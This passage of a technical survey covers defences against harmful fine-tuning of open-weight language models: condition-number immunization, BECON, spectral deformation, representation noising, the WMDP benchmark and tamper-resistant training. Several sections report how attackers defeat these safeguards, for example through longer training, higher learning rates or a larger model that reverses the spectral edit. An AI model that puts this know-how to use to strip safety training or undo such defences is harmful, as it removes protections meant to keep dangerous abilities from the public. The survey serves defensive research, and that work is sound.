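where *w*₀ is the starting point and *w*\* the best solution. With κ = 1, one step is enough. With κ = 100, the bound guarantees only that each step removes 1% of the remaining squared distance. When κ is large, the number of steps that the bound allows for grows roughly in proportion to it.

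### A three-part definition

The definition assumes a linear feature extractor, which multiplies each input by a square matrix θ, and an attacker who trains only a new linear final layer, with squared error as the loss. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian for the final layer is then

*H*(θ) = θᵀ*K*θ,

where *K* is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input feature varies and how the features vary together. The labels don't appear in this formula.

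Write κ_R(θ) for the condition number on the restricted data and κ_P(θ) for the one on the permitted data. Replacing θ with *I*, the matrix that changes nothing, gives the condition numbers for someone who trains directly on the raw inputs. A model is immunized if it meets three requirements:

- κ_R(θ) ≫ κ_R(*I*). The restricted task is much harder to learn from the model's features than from the raw inputs.
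- κ_P(θ) ≤ κ_P(*I*). The permitted task is no harder to learn from the features than from the raw inputs.
- With its best final layer, the model does about as well on the permitted task as a model without immunization.

The first requirement resembles Henderson and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialized network, because in both cases the attacker would do better without the released model. The second makes trainability part of the definition, unlike Deng and colleagues' intactness requirement, but the only permitted task it covers is the one the model was pre-trained on. An invertible linear extractor always meets the third requirement, because the final layer can compensate for anything the extractor does.

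The definition uses ≫ without a numerical threshold, so it doesn't specify how much slower an attack must become before a model counts as immunized.

### A worked example

Suppose the data have two uncorrelated features. In the permitted data the second feature varies more, and in the restricted data the first one does:

*K*_P = diag(1, 4) and *K*_R = diag(4, 1),

where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal and all other entries are zero. Both condition numbers are 4 on the raw inputs. Now let the extractor double the first feature and leave the second alone, so θ = diag(2, 1). Doubling a feature multiplies its curvature by four:

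- Permitted task: *H* = diag(4 × 1, 1 × 4) = diag(4, 4), so κ_P = 1.
- Restricted task: *H* = diag(4 × 4, 1 × 1) = diag(16, 1), so κ_R = 16.

The bound then gives the number of steps that is sure to cut the squared error in the weights to 1% of its starting value:

| | κ, raw inputs | Steps | κ, with extractor | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | 4 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted task | 4 | 17 | 16 | 72 |

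For the restricted task, (15/16)ᵗ first falls below 0.01 at *t* = 72, whereas (3/4)ᵗ does so at *t* = 17. One change to the extractor has made the permitted task easy and slowed fine-tuning on the restricted task by a factor of about four.

This works because the two datasets vary most in different directions. If their covariance matrices are identical, then θᵀ*K*θ and its condition number are the same for both tasks, so an extractor that slows one task slows the other equally.

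Zheng and colleagues state the limit more broadly, for any two datasets that vary in the same directions in the same order of importance, but this claim is too broad. For example, the second feature has the larger variance both in permitted data with covariance diag(1, 100) and in restricted data with covariance diag(1, 4). An extractor of diag(10, 1) lowers κ_P from 100 to 1 and raises κ_R from 4 to 25. Immunization is possible here because the permitted data have much more unequal variances than the restricted data, so equalizing the permitted variances overcorrects the restricted ones.

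### Two penalties in place of a simulated attacker

MLAC, SOPHON and IMMA all simulate fine-tuning in an inner loop. Zheng and colleagues' method instead computes the two Hessians and adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss. The ordinary loss keeps the model good at the permitted task.

The first penalty, applied to the permitted task, is half the difference between the largest and the average squared singular values of the Hessian. It is zero only when all the singular values are equal. The second, applied to the restricted task, is the reciprocal of half the difference between the average and the smallest squared singular values, so training lowers it by moving the smallest singular value further from the rest. In the worked example, the extractor reduces the first penalty from 3.75 to 0 and the second from 0.27 to 0.016.

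Singular values are awkward to train on because which one is largest or smallest can change abruptly. Zheng and colleagues prove that each penalty has a usable gradient as long as the extreme value is unique, and that a small enough step on either penalty alone moves the condition number in the intended direction. They multiply each penalty's gradient by the inverse of the corresponding covariance matrix so that this guarantee carries over from the Hessian to the extractor's weights. They acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold once training adds the two penalties to the ordinary loss, so the defender has to balance the three terms by trial and error.

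The method needs inputs from the restricted task but not their labels. This would help a defender who has images of the kind they want to block but no one to label them.

### Results on linear models

Zheng and colleagues score the results with the relative immunization ratio. This is the factor by which the extractor changes κ on the restricted task, divided by the corresponding factor on the permitted task. The worked example scores (16/4) / (1/4) = 16, and a useless method scores about 1.

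Their first test used house sales described by 79 features and split into two groups by zoning class. Predicting the size of the lot was the permitted task, and predicting the sale price was the restricted one. The middle columns show each condition number as a multiple of its value on the raw data:

| Method | Restricted task | Permitted task | Relative immunization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted-task penalty alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
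| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimizing κ directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Both penalties | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

A version of IMMA adapted to the linear setting slowed convergence on both tasks, as did the restricted-task penalty alone. The full method made the restricted task about 19 times worse conditioned and the permitted task about 19 times better conditioned.

In the third row, optimizing κ directly gave a ratio of 93 but hardly affected the restricted task, because nearly all of the ratio came from making the permitted task easier. A high ratio can therefore be misleading, and a defender who wants to stop an attacker should check the first column before the last.

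For the second test, Zheng and colleagues turned the MNIST digits into ten yes-or-no tasks and tried all 90 pairings of a permitted digit with a restricted one. Their method succeeded in every pairing, with an average ratio of 70. IMMA succeeded in one and averaged 1.8. Direct optimization of κ also averaged 70, but it varied widely between runs and failed in 32 pairings. With the full method, the condition number for the restricted digit rose by a factor of 6.3 on average.

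### Results on deep networks

The theory does not cover networks with non-linear layers, so Zheng and colleagues tested those empirically. They used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They retrained only the last two blocks of the ResNet and the last block of the ViT. The restricted tasks were recognising car models (Stanford Cars) and the country where a photograph was taken (Country211).

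| Network and restricted task | κ, restricted | κ, permitted | Ratio | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

IMMA's ratio was below 1 in all four cases. When Zheng and colleagues trained final layers on the car pictures, accuracy rose most slowly on the models immunized with their own method.

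The ViT results are encouraging because ImageNet accuracy rose slightly after immunization. The ResNet lost three to six points of accuracy, and the immunization effect was modest. If the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, an attacker fine-tuning the model to recognise cars would need about two and a half times as many steps, which is a small obstacle when the original attack takes minutes.

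These experiments also relax the definition by comparing the immunized model with the original network instead of with raw pixels, so a model could score well and still be a far better starting point than no model at all. The attacker trains only the final layer, so neither the theory nor the tests cover someone who downloads the weights and retrains the last block or the whole network.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

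Nguyen and colleagues point out that the convergence result gives only an upper bound on the error after *t* steps. Raising κ loosens this bound, but an attacker may still do much better than the bound.

In the worked example, suppose the attacker's final layer starts at zero and the right weights on the raw inputs are 1 and 1. With a learning rate matched to the steepest direction, the first step removes 82% of the loss on the immunized features and 89% on the raw inputs. Immunization barely slows this first step but slows the later ones, so removing 99% of the loss takes 24 steps instead of 6. An attacker who only needs a usable model may not care about those later steps.

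To show that fine-tuning is slow, a defender needs a bound from below. Nguyen and colleagues prove one of this form:

(excess loss after *t* steps) ≥ *a*ᵗ · (excess loss at the start) − *c* · (weighted sum of the squared gradients along the way).

Excess loss is the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. The number *a* is 1 − 1/κ or its cube, depending on the learning rate, and *c* grows with the learning rate. A large κ brings *a* close to 1, which keeps the first term high. But large gradients make the second term cancel the first, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The defender therefore needs the loss on the harmful data to be badly conditioned and to have small gradients, which means a plateau around the released weights.

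Nguyen and colleagues explain that training anchors their model at a point where it refuses harmful requests, and that the plateau surrounds this point. Gradients also vanish when a model has finished learning a task, but in their account the small gradient here doesn't mean that the model has already learned the harmful one. Before any attack, their immunized model gave harmful answers to 0.67% of malicious questions, compared with 0.81% for a model with ordinary safety training.

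The proof still makes the strong assumptions that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of a language model's loss, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent, with each step computed on the whole dataset. The bound also depends on the gradients at every step of the attack, but a defender can directly flatten the loss only near the released weights.

### BECON

BECON, Nguyen and colleagues' method for language models, trains on harmful requests, some paired with refusals and others with harmful answers. Its objective has three parts.

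The first is ordinary refusal training.

The second builds the plateau by penalising how much the harmful loss drops after a trial step of fixed length from the current weights, taken in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. For a short step, the drop is approximately the step length times the length of the gradient, so reducing the drop flattens the loss. The method gives the most weight to harmful examples whose loss changes most in the trial step. The trial step simulates a single-step attack, and the method closely resembles an earlier defence called Booster.

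The third part worsens the conditioning. A model with billions of weights has a Hessian far too large to compute, so BECON approximates it using gradients. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes one gradient per group. The longest gradient gives a lower limit on the approximate Hessian's largest curvature, and the shortest gives an upper limit on its smallest. Training lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest. The plateau term shortens gradients in general, so it partly works against the conditioning terms, and in the published settings it has 50 times their weight.

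Nguyen and colleagues checked the stand-in on a small model with 0.6 billion weights. In the one set of trained weights they examined, the largest curvature rose during training, the smallest fell, and the condition number grew as intended. Nobody has made the same measurement on the larger models in the main experiments.

### Which part does the work

The main experiments imitate a company that sells fine-tuning. A customer submits 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful and the rest come from a harmless task, and the company fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on them with LoRA. The fine-tuned model then answers 699 malicious questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of its answers that an automatic classifier flags as harmful.

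When the innocent task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score was 23.94 with no defence beyond ordinary refusal training. Worsening the conditioning alone reduced it to 20.13, the plateau alone reduced it to 10.40, and the two together reduced it to 3.72. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 10.9% to 15.4%.

On this evidence the plateau does most of the work and conditioning alone does little. The paper's appendix gives a different picture for two other innocent tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) and sorting news articles by subject (AG News):

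| Harmful score | No defence | Conditioning alone | Plateau alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.94 | 20.13 | 10.40 | 3.72 |
| SST2 | 36.29 | 12.49 | 13.07 | 11.16 |
| AG News | 34.57 | 13.59 | 15.93 | 13.59 |

Here conditioning alone did slightly better than the plateau alone, and on AG News adding the plateau to conditioning made no difference. On a newer model, Qwen3-4B, conditioning alone beat the full method on GSM8K (3.05 versus 4.77). The two parts clearly complement each other in the GSM8K test on Llama, but the size of that effect is not typical.

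Conditioning may not fully explain why the conditioning terms work. Shortening the shortest group gradient also flattens the harmful loss somewhat, which is another way to produce a plateau. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted the original method of Zheng and colleagues to Llama-2-7B, it gave no protection. Its harmful scores, between 27.75 and 38.57, were a few points worse than those with no defence. This version targeted the curvature of the model's features, as the theory for a linear final layer suggests, while the attacker trained weights throughout the network.

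Compared with ordinary safety training and three other defences, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine combinations of model and innocent task. Booster scored slightly lower in the ninth. BECON's protection also held when the customer's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the defender's.

### When the attacker controls the training

An attacker with open weights can choose the learning rate and number of epochs, which a company selling fine-tuning would otherwise set, and can train on harmful data alone. Nguyen and colleagues ran this attack on Llama-2-7B for different lengths of time. For comparison, they included Tamirisa and colleagues' tamper-resistant training (TAR), representation noising (RepNoise), Booster, and Vaccine, a defence that trains the model to tolerate disturbances in its internal representations.

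| Harmful score after | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON's protection was almost complete after five epochs but had mostly gone by fifty. Booster, which has no conditioning terms, did slightly better than BECON from ten epochs onwards, so these results give little reason to think conditioning helps against a long attack. The table has no undefended model, but five quite different methods end up within eight points of one another, which suggests that none of them was still giving much protection.

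BECON was vulnerable to higher learning rates as well as longer training. When the attacker trained for five epochs at five times the original learning rate, BECON's harmful score rose from 1.0 to 34.3. This fits the lower bound, which gives a weaker guarantee as either the learning rate or the number of steps increases.

Each of these figures comes from a single run. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack three times for RepNoise and BECON, whose order looked odd. RepNoise then averaged 32.3, with one run at 15.7 and another at 44.4, while BECON averaged 25.6 and varied little. The original low figure for RepNoise at 20 epochs was evidently due to chance.

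In another test, the attack updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and BECON's score stayed below 6. But the attack used only 100 harmful examples and at most five epochs, so the result is weak evidence that BECON would resist a determined attacker.

The last test, which also used small attacks, concerned hazardous knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues used an existing unlearning method to train the chat model Zephyr-7B to lose knowledge of dangerous biology. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell to 26%, about the level of guessing. Three epochs of fine-tuning on the forgotten material brought accuracy back to 51%, but it stayed at 26% when the unlearning had included BECON's extra terms. In a variant with 60 examples for relearning, accuracy was 63% without those terms and 36% with them.

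The protection reduced some of Llama-2-7B's general ability. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on easy science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on common-sense sentence completion, but hardly changed on a broad test of knowledge. The immunized model could still learn sentiment and news classification at least as well as the ordinary model, but after harmless fine-tuning it reached 16.0% on GSM8K, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary model.

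### Spectral deformation

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask what any method of this kind could achieve. They start from another classical bound. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds *L*, then gradient descent finds a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within about

(*L* · *d* / ε)² steps,

where *d* is the distance from the starting weights to a solution. This too is a number of steps that suffices, so Nguyen and colleagues' objection applies to it as well.

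The bound suggests that a defender could increase either the distance or the curvature. A third option is to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, which is how Henderson and colleagues described MLAC's aim. Rosati and colleagues reject this third option because earlier research indicates that such minima are rare in deep networks, very hard to find, and easy to escape by adding noise to training. A pre-trained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks, so they also reject increasing the distance, leaving curvature as the remaining option.

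A two-weight network shows how much a defender can increase the curvature of the loss without changing the network's outputs. Suppose the network computes *y* = *b* · *a* · *x* with *a* = *b* = 1. Changing *a* to 1,000 and *b* to 1/1,000 leaves every output the same. But the curvature of the squared error with respect to *b* is proportional to *a*², so it becomes a million times larger, and the highest learning rate at which training doesn't diverge becomes a million times lower. At rates that low, limited numerical precision can make the updates ineffective.

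Rosati and colleagues' spectral deformation (SpecDef) does this to a full-sized network. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds a layer next to each matrix that cancels the effect on the output. The defender needs no harmful data or training, and the edit takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. Even with a factor of one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about a point.

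In the main test, Rosati and colleagues edited five layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous biology, then fine-tuned it to restore the knowledge. Without the edit, the attack succeeded within 120 steps at all five learning rates. With a factor of 10,000, the model broke down within about 13 steps at every rate. They count a breakdown as a successful defence, as Henderson and colleagues would, because the attacker ends up with a useless model. Optimizers that estimate the curvature and adjust for it did not defeat the edit either, although stopping every run with one of them, Muon, took a factor of 100,000.

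Too small a factor can help the attacker, because larger curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up training until it diverges. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, the attack took 293 steps on the unedited model. With a factor of 1,000, it took 33 steps on average, though at least one of the three runs broke down. A factor of one million made every run fail.

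Unlike immunization, SpecDef slows fine-tuning on every task, permitted or not, so it fails the second requirement in Zheng and colleagues' definition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that a later method might restrict the effect to particular data by choosing which singular values to enlarge, but they have not built one.

### A limit on slowing convergence

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo their method and any other that leaves a model's outputs unchanged but raises the largest curvature of its loss as far as the defender likes. Their first theorem shows that any such method has to work through the singular values of the weight matrices. The second shows how much larger a model the attacker needs to reverse the change. If the largest of these singular values is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M* by using a model about *k* times as large.

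The root puts the defender at a disadvantage. If *M* is one million, a model twice as large reduces it to 1,000, and one three times as large reduces it to 100. Squaring *M* only doubles the model size the attacker needs. The resources needed for the attack therefore grow in proportion to model size, but only with the logarithm of *M*.

In a test on a model with 360 million weights, Rosati and colleagues edited every layer and then reversed the protection. Reversing it required a model about 4 times as large for a factor of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. Memory use rose from 1.6 to as much as 9.3 gigabytes, and a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A hobbyist could easily meet these requirements for a model this small. Tenfold growth in a leading open-weight model would put the attack beyond most individuals, but not beyond a company or a government.

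The theorems assume that the training data are bounded and that the network's non-linear parts don't amplify their inputs or curve too sharply. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common modern designs under further technical conditions. They also assume an attacker who has the weights, understands the defence and has the resources for the larger model. The analysis excludes attackers who could train a model from scratch, or copy the protected model's abilities into another by training on its outputs, since they don't need to defeat the safeguard.

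Rosati and colleagues conclude that convergence-rate control can't provide security guarantees for open-weight models. They have proved this for their own class of methods. Extending the conclusion to every method that slows fine-tuning is less well supported, because their case against local minima and distance rests on earlier findings rather than a theorem. The formal analysis also covers only changes that slow learning on all data alike, whereas Zheng and colleagues' method and BECON slow it on particular data and alter the model's behaviour as well as its curvature. BECON's plateaus belong to a family that Rosati and colleagues consider even easier to defeat. They base that on experiments with older defences, but BECON's collapse at 50 epochs suggests that they are right in practice.

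The theorem does not apply to a model that never had the dangerous ability, or to protection from outside the weights. Rosati and colleagues propose investigating hardware that verifies what it runs, and encryption that lets a user compute with a model without reading it. They also leave open whether combining several defences could make the reversal harder than their theorem implies.

### Safety and security regimes

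Whether a linear slowdown matters depends on who is fine-tuning the model, and Rosati and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the safety regime, no adversary is trying to get around the safeguard, so slowing the harmful change can be enough. For example, a user may accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for something harmless, or an automated training process may drift towards harmful behaviour because that earns a higher reward. A developer may also want the safeguard so that it can show it acted responsibly and limit its liability.

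In the security regime, someone is trying to defeat the protection. Rosati and colleagues expect slow convergence to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help developing weapons.

SpecDef is poorly suited to the safety regime because the people most likely to weaken refusals by accident are those fine-tuning for harmless purposes, and it stops them from fine-tuning at all. BECON suits those users better, since it lets a model learn most harmless tasks while keeping its refusals largely intact. BECON also gets its best results in the test where a company runs the training, and a customer can slip in harmful examples but can't raise the learning rate or train for 50 epochs.

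## Tamper-resistant training for hazardous knowledge

Zheng and colleagues tied immunization to the condition number in 2025. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), whose group later built SpecDef, had already defined immunization for language models in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, basing the definition on the attacker's limited computing power. They assume an attacker who has the weights of a safety-trained model, a set of harmful examples and enough computing power for some number of training steps, but not enough to train a large language model from scratch. A defence works if the attacker runs out of steps before the model becomes harmful.

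People were already using fine-tuning to remove safeguards. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and got 267 results for "uncensored" language models, 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many of these models were for role-play or research, and the researchers found none trained explicitly for fraud or other crimes.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

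The defender first chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold φ, the highest score it will accept. An immunized model meets four conditions:

- Resistance: fine-tuning on harmful data does not push the score above φ. Strong resistance means that this holds for any number of training steps. Weak resistance means only that crossing φ takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: before any attack, the model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
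- Generalization: the defence also works against harmful examples that the defender did not have. These may be new examples of the same kind (in-domain) or of a different kind (cross-domain), as when a defender trains against toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers.
- Trainability: the model can learn a harmless task about as well as the original, in about the same number of steps.

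Weak resistance is close to the computation measure that Henderson and colleagues defined but did not test. Showing strong resistance probably requires a mathematical proof, since no experiment can cover every length of attack.

Trainability is optional in this scheme, because a model that nobody can fine-tune still protects the public. The practical argument for including it is that many people with no bad intentions will want to break a defence that also blocks harmless fine-tuning. The trainability condition is broader than the one Zheng and colleagues later adopted.

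Rosati and colleagues preferred "immunization" to "self-destruction" partly because a defender may want the model to keep working after someone tries to train it for harm. Their own small demonstration did not achieve this. They trained the chat model Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests while raising its loss on harmful answers, then attacked it with 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and the average stayed at 1.22, the same as for the original model. But the answers were strings of unconnected words, and the model could no longer learn a harmless task, so a harmfulness score alone can't distinguish a model that resists the attack from one that has broken down.

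### Representation noising

Three months later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed a defence meant to satisfy all four conditions. They started from evidence that refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only routes around them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. Representation noising (RepNoise) tries to remove the information that those abilities depend on. Its training reduces

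ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The last is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term is subtracted. The middle term measures, layer by layer, how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise. In RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues compute this distance with MMD, which non-transferable learning had used to push two domains apart, and minimize it to pull harmful representations towards noise. A representation that was pure noise would carry no information about the input, so later layers could not build a harmful answer from it.

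The main test used BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. The attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 examples at one of three learning rates, and a classifier scored the resulting answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The table shows the mildest and the most intense of the six attacks:

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
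|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise never scored above 0.13 in the six attacks. The third row shows that raising the loss on harmful answers gives little protection without the noise term.

The noise also has to reach the lowest layers. When Rosati and colleagues left those layers unchanged during the defence, the attack succeeded as if there were no defence. Leaving the top third of the network unchanged made almost no difference to the result.

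RepNoise did well on stability, since scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by no more than 0.02. It also did well on trainability, since the defended model learned as much as the original on five tasks that involve turning text into structured data.

RepNoise's results on generalization were mixed. When the defender left out whole types of harm, such as violent crime, and the attacker then trained on exactly those, the score stayed at 0.14 or below. But all of this data came from BeaverTails. Training on a different set of harmful questions, HEx-PHI, broke the defence, and defending against harmful answers gave no protection against fine-tuning on toxic text. This is a serious limitation for open weights, because a defender usually won't know which harmful dataset an attacker will use. Rosati and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise,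 and that it was sensitive to its own settings.

In one control experiment, they trained a network with random initial weights on 10,000 harmful examples, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the attacked Llama model. That network had learned only to imitate the examples, so the classifier evidently gives high scores to text that looks harmful, whether or not it would help anyone do harm. A defender worried that a model could help somebody make a weapon needs a test of what the model knows.

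### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000.

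A public test of how to build weapons would itself help people to build them. The questions therefore cover knowledge that lies close to the dangerous material:

- Precursors: research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before the design of new viruses, so a model that has lost the first should also have lost much of the second.
- Neighbours: questions about making or obtaining chemicals vary widely in how dangerous they are, and the benchmark uses ones near the boundary of what is too sensitive to publish.
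- Components: a cyberweapon needs a way to infect a machine, a trigger and a payload. The benchmark asks about the parts that are mainly useful for attack.

The developers removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts looked at every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then helped check the set against American export controls.

Li and colleagues used the 122 sensitive biology questions that the developers had removed to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. They privately tested the language model Zephyr-7B on the removed questions before and after training it to forget hazardous biology. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. This is good evidence that the proxy works for biology, though it comes from a small model and a small set of questions.

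Low scores on the benchmark are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge needed to make a weapon, but a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which alters a model's internal activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on ordinary text. RMU lowered WMDP scores with little loss of general ability, but they designed it for companies that keep their weights private. If a customer's fine-tuning restored the hazardous knowledge, the company could apply RMU again before deploying the model. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address relearning in open models. Rishub Tamirisa and Bhrugu Bharathi, two of WMDP's many authors, then led a project on that problem.

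### What counts as tamper-resistant

Tamirisa and colleagues released their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), in August 2024. They use "tampering" for any attack that modifies the weights. Their attacker can change every weight but has a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They assume nobody will spend a large fraction of what pre-training cost. The threat model excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a safeguard without changing the weights.

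"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" calls a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. Like most definitions in this field, this one has no numerical threshold. General ability must also be measured, because replacing all the weights with noise would give perfect resistance. For hazardous knowledge, the safety measure is the error rate on one of the three WMDP subjects. The measure of general ability is accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

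### The algorithm

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use one they call random mapping. On hazardous text, training pushes the model's representation of each token (a word or part of a word) towards a random vector assigned to that token. Simultaneous training on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities.

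The second phase makes this safeguard hard to remove. It repeats the following round 750 times:

1. The defender picks a simulated attack. For biosecurity there are six, which combine three choices of training data with two learning rates. One choice of data starts with harmless text and switches to hazardous text at a random point.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. At intervals along the way, for example every four steps, it computes a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not seen. The gradients of these losses are averaged into *g*_TR.
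4. On harmless text, it computes the gradient *g*_retain of a loss that rewards keeping the model's general abilities.
5. It updates the released weights by θ ← θ − η(λ_TR · *g*_TR + λ_retain · *g*_retain), where the two λs set the balance between the aims.

The retain loss in the fourth step has two parts:

*L*_LM(θ, *x*) + ‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖².

*L*_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The vector *h*_θ(*x*) contains the model's internal states as it processes the harmless text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) contains the states from before this phase began. The second part penalises any difference between the two. SOPHON and MLAC protected the permitted task only through its loss, so the internal states could change as long as the answers stayed right.

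Computing the third step exactly would be infeasible. The attacked weights are θ + δ, where δ is the total change the simulated attacker made. Since δ depends on θ, an exact gradient would require differentiating through all 64 training steps on a model with eight billion weights. TAR instead treats δ as a constant, so it computes the gradient at θ + δ and applies it directly to θ, much as Finn and colleagues did in the first-order version of MAML.

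This approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose a model has one weight *w*, the attacker's loss is *w*² and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step multiplies *w* by 0.8, so after 64 steps the starting point has almost no influence on where the attacker ends up. The exact gradient would include a factor of 0.8⁶⁴, less than a millionth, which TAR leaves out. On a plateau, however, the curvature is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1. The approximation should therefore improve as the defence starts to work, which may help explain why such a crude shortcut is good enough.

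Measuring the loss at several points along one simulated attack also saves computation, because each point represents a shorter attack. With one 64-step run per round, 750 rounds take 48,000 simulated steps, compared with 800,000 for MLAC on a model about two thousand times smaller. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight high-end graphics processors and chose 64 steps as a compromise. In tests with 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations gave longer-lasting protection.

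### From cross-entropy to entropy

The most important change from MLAC is the outer loop's loss. MLAC raises the attacker's own loss, which for a language model is next-token cross-entropy. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, this hindered the attacker only in the first steps of the simulated attack.

TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

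*H* = −Σ *p* · log *p*.

The difference is easy to see with a vocabulary of four words:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on one wrong word, 1% on each of the others | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| 25% on every word | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Maximizing cross-entropy favors confident mistakes, whereas maximizing entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability. SOPHON's uniform loss has nearly the same aim as maximizing entropy. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76 nats.

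With the entropy loss, the outer loop eventually kept entropy high at all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high level instead of just raising its starting point. Their support for this is mainly empirical. They capped the cross-entropy in this comparison, so its failure can't be due only to the lack of an upper limit, which would let a huge loss in the first few steps make up for low losses later.

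The flat stretch lasted for many more steps than the simulated attack. In one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. Entropy stayed close to its maximum for the first 200 steps or so. When the same attack was run on a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, it took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which hazardous knowledge returns.

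### Results on hazardous knowledge

The main experiments, from 2024, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate protected model for each subject. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and each of the other two in 24, usually for 500 steps, and repeated each attack three times. The attacks varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and data, and two of them used LoRA.

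| Subject and defence | General knowledge | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
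| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

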